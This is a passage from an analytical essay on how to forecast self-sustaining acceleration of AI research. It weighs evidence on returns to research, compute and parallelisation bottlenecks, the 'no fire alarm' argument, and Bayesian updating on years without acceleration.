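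Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability that it will happen. The efficiency estimate also comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the method that went wrong for chess.

Learning exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this growth rate differ about tenfold. On this model, a forecaster should give less weight to record test scores than to how quickly the computing needed to match last year's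 scores is falling. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so even a very good measurement of efficiency growth would not settle whether acceleration will occur.

Cunningham and colleagues analyse the full feedback loop, taking r to be about 1. Each tripling of software efficiency then needs three times the research effort of the one before. A tripling also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about seven points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those seven points triple the research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

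Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think each point is becoming more valuable, which an average over 16 points could hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%.

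*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would alone, because an improvement at one makes research easier at the others. A low estimate from inside one company is therefore weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks.

Even a perfect measurement of r would change some forecasts less than this view might suggest. Suppose the forecaster who gives self-sustaining acceleration a 20% chance by 2046 also thinks r has a 50% chance of being above 1 when AI takes over the research. Learning for certain that r will be above 1 would raise their estimate only to 40%, because AI may still not take over the research in time, while learning that it will be below 1 would cut the estimate to roughly zero.

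### A list of evidence from January 2026

In January 2026 a LessWrong author published *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, where a "software-only takeoff" means software improving faster and faster until it produces superintelligent AI. The post says how strongly each kind of evidence would count:

| Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong |
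| Studies show that extra research labour produces compounding gains, especially a good randomised trial or work that separates labour from compute | Strong |
| Academics with a few chips, or Chinese companies under export limits, keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong |
| Methods found in small experiments also work at large scale | Strong |
| Companies with less compute keep up with richer rivals through talent, as Anthropic has | Medium |
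| AI coders make engineers much more productive | Weaker |
| Algorithmic progress barely slows over the next few years, or brain research shows that far better learning algorithms exist | Relatively weak |
| Conceptual or mathematical work proves particularly useful for AI | Weak |

Coding ranks low because the author expects judgement in choosing good research problems, rather than coding ability, to limit progress once AI does all the work. The author expected some evidence within a year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030.

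The list is unusually specific, but "strong" could mean a likelihood ratio of 3 or of 30, so readers who agree on every row could still change their estimates by very different amounts. It also includes only evidence for a takeoff, so each row needs a date by which the absence of that evidence would count against one.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and co-workers that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new algorithms help only on bigger computers, progress would slow once computing power stopped growing. This is evidence against a software-only takeoff, though perhaps not strong evidence, because developers expected to have more computing power every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would do well without it.

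Continued acceleration after the supply of AI chips stops growing would be strong evidence because it would separate the two inputs that have always grown together. Suppose the supply has stopped growing, which lowered the estimate of the forecaster in the previous section from 20% to 14%. The forecaster now gives two years of continued acceleration a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Seeing it would raise their estimate to 62%, and not seeing it would lower it to 8%.

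The test is easy to misread, however, because the number of chips in use keeps growing even after production reaches a limit. If capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year and factories then make the same amount every year, capacity still grows by 70% in the first year, 41% in the second and 29% in the third. A company can also buy a larger share of the supply or move chips from serving customers to research. A fair test would track the compute each company spends on research and allow a few years for its growth to slow. Continued acceleration after that would be strong evidence, partly because it would come late enough to be close to a direct observation of the thing being forecast.

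A randomised trial could give some research teams twice as much labour as others, with the same compute, and compare their progress. This would avoid the problem of labour and compute growing together, but it would measure λ, not r. If doubling the labour made progress 50% faster, λ would be about 0.58, and r would be above 1 only if β were lower than that. Measuring β takes years, because it requires tracking how much harder progress becomes for similar teams as the software improves. An impressive result from a single trial should therefore change an estimate less than the list implies, unless someone also has a good measurement of β.

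A commenter on the post objected more broadly that a software-only takeoff may depend on some mental ability that AI can increase but people hardly can, such as learning far more from each experiment. If so, we would learn little from returns to human research about what happens once AI begins to scale that ability up. The author replied that the first AI systems to do research will probably resemble a large human workforce, so low returns now would make the process less likely to start. That seems right for the early stages, and it is a good reason to repeat the measurements as AI takes over more of the work.

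### Experiments that could measure the returns

Cunningham and colleagues propose the most direct experiment, in which AI companies would give teams random amounts of both labour and experiment compute. It would show how much each input contributes and whether extra labour becomes less useful when compute is scarce. It would be hard to run, since a company would have to deprive some teams of staff or chips. An easier version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The easiest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses are much weaker evidence than an experiment, but a company could collect them in a week and check some of them later.

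A separate trial would give researchers AI models of different ability and measure how much more the researchers achieve with the more capable ones. The result would replace the estimate of 9% per point, which is currently based on engineers' impressions of their own productivity.

Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the compute used to train each model since 2024 and a breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They found no public data on the last of these, which may be changing fastest. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input has been rising much faster than staff numbers, the same software progress implies a lower r.

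As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment as one they would like companies to run. The nearest substitute they cite is a study that used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how far one can replace the other, and its results were inconclusive.

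## The view that bottlenecks will keep progress gradual

Most people who expect gradual progress accept that AI is already speeding up AI research, but they think something other than the number of researchers will soon hold that research back. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, but he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects AI to become central to building AI. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he predicts that friction will cancel much of each gain, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

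Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, is a milder sceptic. He thinks automated research will probably still cause a technological explosion. But in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that the usual argument for one leaves out how hard it is to divide research among a great many workers at once.

The sceptics propose four bottlenecks between them: too little compute for experiments, tasks that AI cannot do, steps that must happen in sequence, and ideas that get harder to find. Evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others. Lambert is talking about the next few years and Naam about "anytime soon", so someone could agree with nearly everything they say and still give self-sustaining acceleration a fair chance by 2046.

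### Experiment compute

AI researchers might propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires running experiments on chips. The value of extra labour therefore depends on how much it can reduce the need for experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully.

Economists often start with a Cobb-Douglas function:

research = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

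If a is one half, ten times the labour with the same compute produces √10, or about 3.2, times as much research. Another tenfold increase multiplies it by 3.2 again, and there is no ceiling. If labour and compute substitute poorly, a different function fits better:

research = [a × labour^(−s) + (1−a) × compute^(−s)]^(−1/s)

A larger s means that they are worse substitutes. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1+s), which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 when research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions. The table starts from one unit of each input and keeps a at one half:

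| Labour, with compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 5.3 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 16 | 2 |

The last column is like a project in which half the time goes to thinking and half to waiting for results. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55% of the original, and thinking infinitely fast cuts it only to 50%.

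The first two columns are a bigger problem for anyone hoping to settle the matter by measurement. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 in one and 2.7 in the other, a difference that a noisy study could easily miss, even though only one of the functions has a ceiling. A company would have to try far larger increases in labour to tell them apart.

What we can infer from r, the returns to software research, also depends on the choice of production function. Under Cobb-Douglas with a at one half, holding compute fixed halves r. If research substitutes poorly for compute, its contribution eventually reaches a limit and progress slows, however high r was.

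Better software might raise that ceiling by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose it doubles what each computing operation achieves. If small experiments remain informative, the same chips can run twice as many useful ones. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, which have also doubled in effective size, the number stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion in the second case. They don't know which case is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

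People who expect an explosion often reply with a thought experiment. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with the usual amount of compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect a company with a huge, fast automated workforce to make correspondingly more. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about having a tenth as many researchers.

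The intuition about the slow company is probably right, but the second step doesn't follow if the inputs are poor substitutes for each other, because a company can suffer badly from losing most of its staff and still gain little from hiring more. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research to 18% of its former level, while raising labour tenfold less than doubles it.

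If compute for experiments is the main constraint, companies that add AI labour without adding chips should see little benefit, and their progress should follow their research compute. Fast progress at a company whose compute had stopped growing would count heavily against this view. The leading companies have not yet tested this, because they keep buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

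Lambert proposed another sign in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025). He reasoned that if AI research accelerated itself, companies would devote much more compute to it, so a fall in research's share of compute relative to serving customers would support his view. But that share might also fall at a company that expected an intelligence explosion, because serving more customers now could help pay for more chips later.

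### Developers with few chips

Some developers already work with much less compute than the leaders. If experiments are the bottleneck, these groups should contribute few new methods and fall further behind.

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind.

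At first sight, a developer that trails the leader by only four months with a tenth of its training compute is a serious problem for the compute view. Training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold every four months. The trailing developer must therefore be getting about 4.5 times as much from each operation as the leader does.

But it may be getting that advantage by copying. Lambert attributes much of the rapid improvement in the later stages of training to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a bigger and stronger one. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's experiments without running them. Knowing what is possible also helps, even without those outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown that such models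 worked. DeepSeek still had to find a method, which it published, but it began with many of the doubts already settled and could avoid some dead ends.

A short lag is therefore likely whether or not experiment compute limits the leaders, so observing one should barely change an estimate. A better test is whether the lag grows when the leaders keep their best models private for longer, as it should if copying explains why the lag is short.

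Universities rarely train models anywhere near the frontier, so their lag in finished models mostly reflects the cost of the final training run. A fairer measure would count the methods they invent that richer companies later adopt at full scale. Some discoveries are cheap. Lambert recalls that in Tülu 3, an openly documented training project, a small artificial dataset meant to teach instruction-following also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, which gives some reason to doubt that an automated workforce could produce such results on demand, though a larger workforce would presumably get lucky more often.

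### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Lambert's main objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

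He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI can do 90% of a job and the rest takes as long as before, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole job only ten times faster.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model, which separates capability (the share α of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (its output per unit of compute on those tasks), makes this limit less severe. More efficient AI is equivalent to a larger AI workforce. However large that workforce grows, research cannot exceed

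human staff ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which allows plentiful work on some tasks to make up partly for scarce work on others. With that value, the model gives these multiples of what the human staff could do alone:

| AI workforce, relative to human staff | Half of tasks automated | 80% of tasks automated |
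|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 33 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 52 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 |

Each column shows why efficiency alone is not enough. With half the tasks automated, going from 100 to 1,000 AI workers per person adds almost nothing, because the work still has to wait for people to do the other half. Capability alone is not enough either, because an AI workforce ten times the size of the human staff can do at most 11 times the staff's work, even if it can do every task.

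According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did with people supervising only at a high level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the August share corresponds to α, an unlimited AI workforce would only slightly more than double research. If α were 80%, the limit would be 62-fold. The comparison is rough, since AI also helps with the other 74% of the work. A sceptic can accept the August figure and still expect gradual progress, but the trend should make them nervous about that view.

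Tadepalli's results differ from Lambert's view on which constraint matters more. Capability improves fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 85% of the simulations, but efficiency does so in only 56%. The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which leaves almost no margin.

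Lambert could fairly answer that METR's tasks are the kind AI is good at. If a week spent deciding what a company should try next is harder to automate than a week of debugging, task length is a poor guide and the capability estimate is too high. People can test this crux by giving AI ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including the two that lead its index of general capability, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Lambert would have predicted this result, but so would many people who expect an explosion in the 2030s, so it bears more on the next few years than on 2046.

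Other evidence has gone against Lambert. In 2025 he pointed to AI's failure to make discoveries despite absorbing so much human knowledge, and thought that training on known problems might even narrow what models could do. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that a model has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, although models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because it also rewards persistence and links between neighbouring fields, and because researchers can check the results.

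The analogy works well for the parts of AI research that have a clear score, but less well for Lambert's examples, such as whether users will like a model that looks better on paper. A proof is either right or wrong, and checking one takes little effort, while checking a training idea may take a large experiment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities, so he is not claiming they can already do the job. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

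If AI conceived and developed a new training method as important as reasoning models, that would largely refute the claim that research is too messy to automate. If Lambert is right, AI will keep setting records on individual metrics, but the people who choose a company's research direction will stay as busy as they are now.

### Work that has to happen in order

Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated workforce could contain 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly half a million that an AI needs for a day's research work.

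Trammell doubts that anyone could use a million researchers at once. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of them could do it in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each change before they know what to try next. AI research has the same problem, since some computations must wait for earlier ones. The researchers would also be useful only if they avoided repeating each other's work and could combine their results.

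Growth models usually assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell instead limits how many can work usefully at once and lets better tools raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly than the technology, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

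*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes early evidence on groups of AI agents from an analysis by Toby Ord. Four agents used about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same performance, so they could in theory finish in half the time. Ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent would with three to five times the tokens. Teams of people scale in roughly the same way, and Ord had hoped the agents would do worse. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, remains sceptical that large swarms will make AI dramatically more capable.

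Small groups of agents provide little evidence for either side, because the disagreement is about what happens with a million agents. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups a fixed time to make a small language model train more efficiently. If he is right, the benefit of each tenfold increase in agents should shrink, perhaps from a factor of four to a factor of two and then to almost nothing. A steady factor across many tenfold increases would count strongly against him. Researchers would also need to test how many more agents can usefully be added when coordination tools improve.

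Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion already allow for a lot of wasted effort. A reply to Lambert's 2025 essay defends *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff in which 200,000 AI researchers each work 40 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 8 million workers, but the scenario assumes they speed up research only about 25-fold. To show that progress will be gradual, a sceptic has to argue that the true speedup is far below 25-fold, not just that agents get in each other's way.

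Delays are a separate bottleneck from crowding, and they would not necessarily keep progress gradual. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. With any such delay, software never reaches infinity in a finite time. But if r is above 1, the exponent of the software level is eventually multiplied by r after every delay. If r is 1.2 and the delay is three months, about the length of a long training run, software that was 10 times better than at the start would be about 16 times better one delay later, about 120 times better after a year and about 20,000 times better after two.

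*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the sceptics' premise. It assumes that new insights must come one after another, so extra copies of an AI add nothing. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still fit a year of insights into a few days.

Delays will keep progress gradual only if each generation takes a long time to build and brings only a modest gain. Large gains at regular intervals would count against the sceptics' view, and large gains at shrinking intervals would count against it more strongly. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes will matter. They note that companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

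### Ideas that get harder to find

The last and oldest of the four bottlenecks is that keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, in fields from drug development to computer hardware. Thorstad (2024) makes the philosophical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on assumptions about growth that their defenders have not supported well enough.

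Smith describes recent work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They think this makes an explosion less likely. The rising cost on its own is weak evidence, because both sides should expect it. Once AI does the research, progress slows only if each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the last. We can't tell whether that is the case from total spending, which includes ever larger purchases of chips.

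Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, but he cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures put the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs. Because both use the same model, the gap probably comes from the inputs, especially how much AI increases researchers' output. Naam draws on OpenAI's data, which he reads as showing a weak loop, while Cunningham and colleagues used estimates by Anthropic's engineers. A good measurement of the increase in output would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about diminishing returns.

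Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. According to Smith, METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up. Naam had acknowledged that he might be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. A single speed-up doesn't refute him, because diminishing returns can follow a burst of easy gains. Several speed-ups in a row, with research staff and compute growing no faster than before, would be very hard for him to explain.

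## The view that no observable fact will give clear warning

The hardware forecasters, the people who study returns to research and the sceptics can all name facts that would change their minds. Others doubt that any fact will settle the question before self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Their arguments are good reasons not to wait for a decisive sign, but much weaker reasons to stop watching for smaller ones.

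### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. When three ordinary students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

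In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that people respond to AI in much the same way. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that there will be signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, before it arrives, but that none of them will work as an alarm.

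Yudkowsky argues partly from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people judge a problem by how hard it looks with their own tools and knowledge, and it can look just as hard two years before the solution as 50 years before. A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected number of remaining rolls is 20 before every roll, including the last.

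The other part concerns how people interpret achievements. The first impressive tasks that AI manages tend to be ones whose difficulty we overestimated. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, we learned mostly that a computer could play chess without general methods. He found the Go program AlphaGo more informative because its methods were more general, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

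He also doubts that experts who call AGI distant base their dates on any model of progress. He once asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. Scores were then between 50% and 60%, and a paper soon reported up to 70%.

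A survey of 352 researchers gave him another reason for doubt. Those asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation gave a combined forecast of 121 years, while those asked a very similar question about every task gave 44 years. Commenters pointed out that the first group had just estimated when several particular occupations would be automated, and may have chosen a later final date to stay consistent. Whether or not that explains the gap, the dates researchers give in surveys are poor evidence about when anything will happen.

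The historical examples are weaker than they look, because Yudkowsky picked technologies that surprised their own inventors. A fair test would also count inventions that have taken far longer than experts expected, such as Good's ultraintelligent machine.

The prediction about agreement has held up better. Yudkowsky expected sceptics near the end to point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and forecasters still disagree about what will follow. This supports his view of how people argue, but it is little evidence of when AI progress will accelerate, since we would expect the same disagreement if that were decades away.

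Even if Yudkowsky is right about agreement, one person can still learn from evidence that others dispute. He did so when AlphaGo made him think that the brain's general learning abilities were easier to match than he had supposed. In the discussion of *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, a response to the essay, one participant objected to treating every AI success as proof that the task was easy. Someone who does this, but expects AGI later after each disappointment, violates conservation of expected evidence, since their estimate can only move later. The objection applies to anyone who would have dismissed AlphaGo as they dismissed Deep Blue.

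### How people respond without alarms

Katja Grace (2021), who has run surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the kind of alarm Yudkowsky describes exists even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert she cites, diners there had seen the smoke and heard the alarms but thought they had time to finish their meals.

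In her view, concern usually grows in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone goes to look, and each reaction makes the next less embarrassing. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. The bombing of Hiroshima is the closest thing to an alarm among her examples, but Japan had still not surrendered three days later.

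If Grace is right, weak evidence has a use that Yudkowsky neglects. A fact that should raise an estimate from 20% to 27% will not make everyone act at once, but it gives a worried person evidence to cite besides their own judgement. Grace also recommends building fire alarms for AI, as people do for fires. That would mean finding measurable benchmarks before there is social pressure over the results, getting respected authorities to agree on the precautions each benchmark calls for, and publishing how far away the benchmarks are.

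Grace's examples don't show that this process would be fast enough. Governments had years to respond to ozone damage, while acceleration inside an AI company might take months. She admits that the usual process doesn't look obviously adequate, and she suspects that people will act on AI too late. Agreeing on the response in advance would save some time.

### An ability that AI still lacks

A stronger argument against early evidence comes from a comment on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, the January 2026 list. The commenter argues that such a takeoff may depend on a mental ability that AI could increase but people hardly can. This might include learning more from each experiment and quickly developing concepts that would take people a thousand years. The commenter compares studying human research to counting the years from 2010 until COVID-19 appeared,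 which would not have shown how fast the virus would spread.

The commenter also argues that without such an ability there would be no software-only takeoff. AI that merely replaced human researchers would improve slowly enough that AI companies would have time to earn tens of trillions of dollars and buy 100 times more computing power. Much of the progress that followed would then be due to hardware.

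This claim concerns the route to superintelligence. Self-sustaining acceleration could begin with much less capable AI, of only ordinary research skill, if it made each doubling of software efficiency take slightly less time than the last. The returns to today's research are directly relevant to whether that could happen.

Under this argument, those returns are useless as evidence only to someone certain that acceleration needs the missing ability. Suppose a forecaster who gives acceleration a 20% chance is waiting for a careful study of whether returns are high enough for it. The study has a 70% chance of finding high returns if acceleration is coming by the ordinary route, and a 30% chance if it is coming through the missing ability or not coming at all.

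| How acceleration would come, if it comes | Estimate after high returns | Estimate after low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly by the ordinary route | 37% | 10% |
| Equally likely by either route | 29% | 15% |
| Certainly through the missing ability | 20% | 20% |

The even split roughly halves the size of each change. This is a substantial loss, but it leaves the study worth doing.

The missing ability may also be observable. If it is the ability to learn more from less data, researchers can test how much data each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. The commenter agrees that AI becomes informative once it starts to increase the ability. The warning might be short, and nobody can test for an ability nobody has thought of, but the argument is a good reason to study AI's own learning as well as its effect on human researchers.

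### Two camps with the same data

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from both sides for a closed workshop lasting a day and a half. They included AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of human performance in some important areas.

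The report gives *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff, as an example of the first camp and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* as an example of the second. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay, both took part.

Participants often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. Some pictured AI doing more and more of the research, with each remaining obstacle soon overcome, until research went 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast. In a second picture, AI might take over much of the work but find too few improvements to keep the process going. In a third, it might speed up coding and experiments, but people would still set the pace because they had to devise research programmes and run data centres. In a fourth, progress might be very fast but keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do.

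All four pictures begin with AI doing a growing share of AI research, so seeing this happen does little to tell them apart. Each camp can also explain away facts that seem to count against it. In 2025 AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as a lack of general intelligence, and the other saw it as a software problem that better tools would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, one side expected the rest to follow faster, while the other thought AI was doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and would soon run out of them.

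Forecasters who agree on the chance of acceleration can end up disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters both give acceleration a 20% chance, and both think that if it is coming, there is an 80% chance that AI will do most research engineering by 2028. If it is not coming, one puts that chance at 30%, and the other, who expects AI to take over the easy tasks first in any case, puts it at 70%. If AI does reach that point by 2028, the first forecaster should raise the estimate for acceleration to 40%, and the second only to 22%.

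Toner and colleagues conclude only that new data "may be insufficient" to resolve the dispute. They base this on listening to people argue, not on measuring how far new facts would change their minds. Someone who says that AI does only the easy tasks has to concede more as it takes over harder ones. Toner and colleagues list AI research tasks in rough order of difficulty: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and warn that AI may succeed at them only shortly before it can do everything. As a partial solution, they suggest timing how long AI takes to get from each level to the next.

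Targeted experiments could also test the two camps' assumptions, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that such experiments are the best way to make progress. A trial that separated the effects of labour and compute would test both camps' assumptions more rigorously than another year of rising test scores.

Despite their doubts, the participants agreed that collecting indicators would be highly valuable. The CSET report marks some of its suggestions as especially valuable and some as especially easy to collect now:

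| | Marked as especially valuable | Not marked as especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked as easy to collect** | Success at tasks that take people a long time; measured pace of AI research; researchers' own impressions | Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments; gap between a company's internal and public models |
| **Not marked as easy** | Success at messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and difficulty of the work that companies delegate to AI | Benchmarks for ideas and for strategy; division of research spending; hiring patterns; new kinds of research work for people |

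Messy tasks, which have vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with or no clear measure of success, are a good test of whether AI has been doing only the easy work. The measured pace of research, such as how quickly the computing needed for a fixed result is falling, helps to show whether automation is producing large enough improvements to sustain itself.

The last entry in the table may deserve more weight than it gets in the report. If people keep finding new research work that AI cannot do, that supports the fourth picture and counts against full automation, and few of the other indicators would reveal it. Hiring patterns deserve less attention, because companies could sideline their researchers well before they stopped employing them. Outsiders can see most of the evidence from inside companies only if the companies choose to release it.

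### What silence proves

If clear signs may never come, it matters how much we can learn from years in which nothing happens. The participant discussed earlier, from the 2011 thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, started out 90% sure that AI was possible, with the expected dates spread evenly from 2000 to 2100.

If AI is impossible, its absence is certain. If AI is possible, the probability of not having seen it yet equals the share of the expected dates still to come. That share is therefore the likelihood ratio for silence:

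new odds = old odds × share of expected dates still to come

Someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive within 100 years, and thinks each year equally likely, starts with odds of 9 to 1. After 11 years without AI, 89% of the possible dates remain, so the odds fall to 8 to 1 and the belief to 89%. The belief is 82% after 50 years, 47% after 90 and 15% after 98. Fifty years of failure should therefore barely lower this person's estimate, so mocking people who expected AI decades ago is a weak argument against AI.

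The thread's opening question was when the chance of a takeoff in the next ten years should start to fall. Under the same assumptions, the chance that AI arrives in the next ten years rises from 9% in 2000 to 16% in 2050 and 47% in 2090 before it begins to fall, so someone can correctly become less sure that AI is possible while becoming more worried about the coming decade.

Another participant instead imagined AI arriving after a single unpredictable breakthrough, as in the example of the die, with an average wait of 50 years from 2000. Reaching 2099 without AI then lowers the belief from 90% to 55%. If AI needs five such breakthroughs in a row, with the same average total wait, the belief falls to 22%. The total wait is then more likely to be close to the average, so a long overrun is more surprising.

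If years pass without acceleration, people who expect it soon should change their estimates most. The next table compares two forecasters who are both 90% sure at the end of 2026 that self-sustaining acceleration is possible. One spreads the possible start dates evenly over the next 20 years, and the other over the next 100.

| Years without acceleration | Belief with dates spread over 20 years | Belief with dates spread over 100 years |
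|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 89% |
| 15 | 69% | 88% |
| 18 | 47% | 88% |
| 19 | 31% | 88% |

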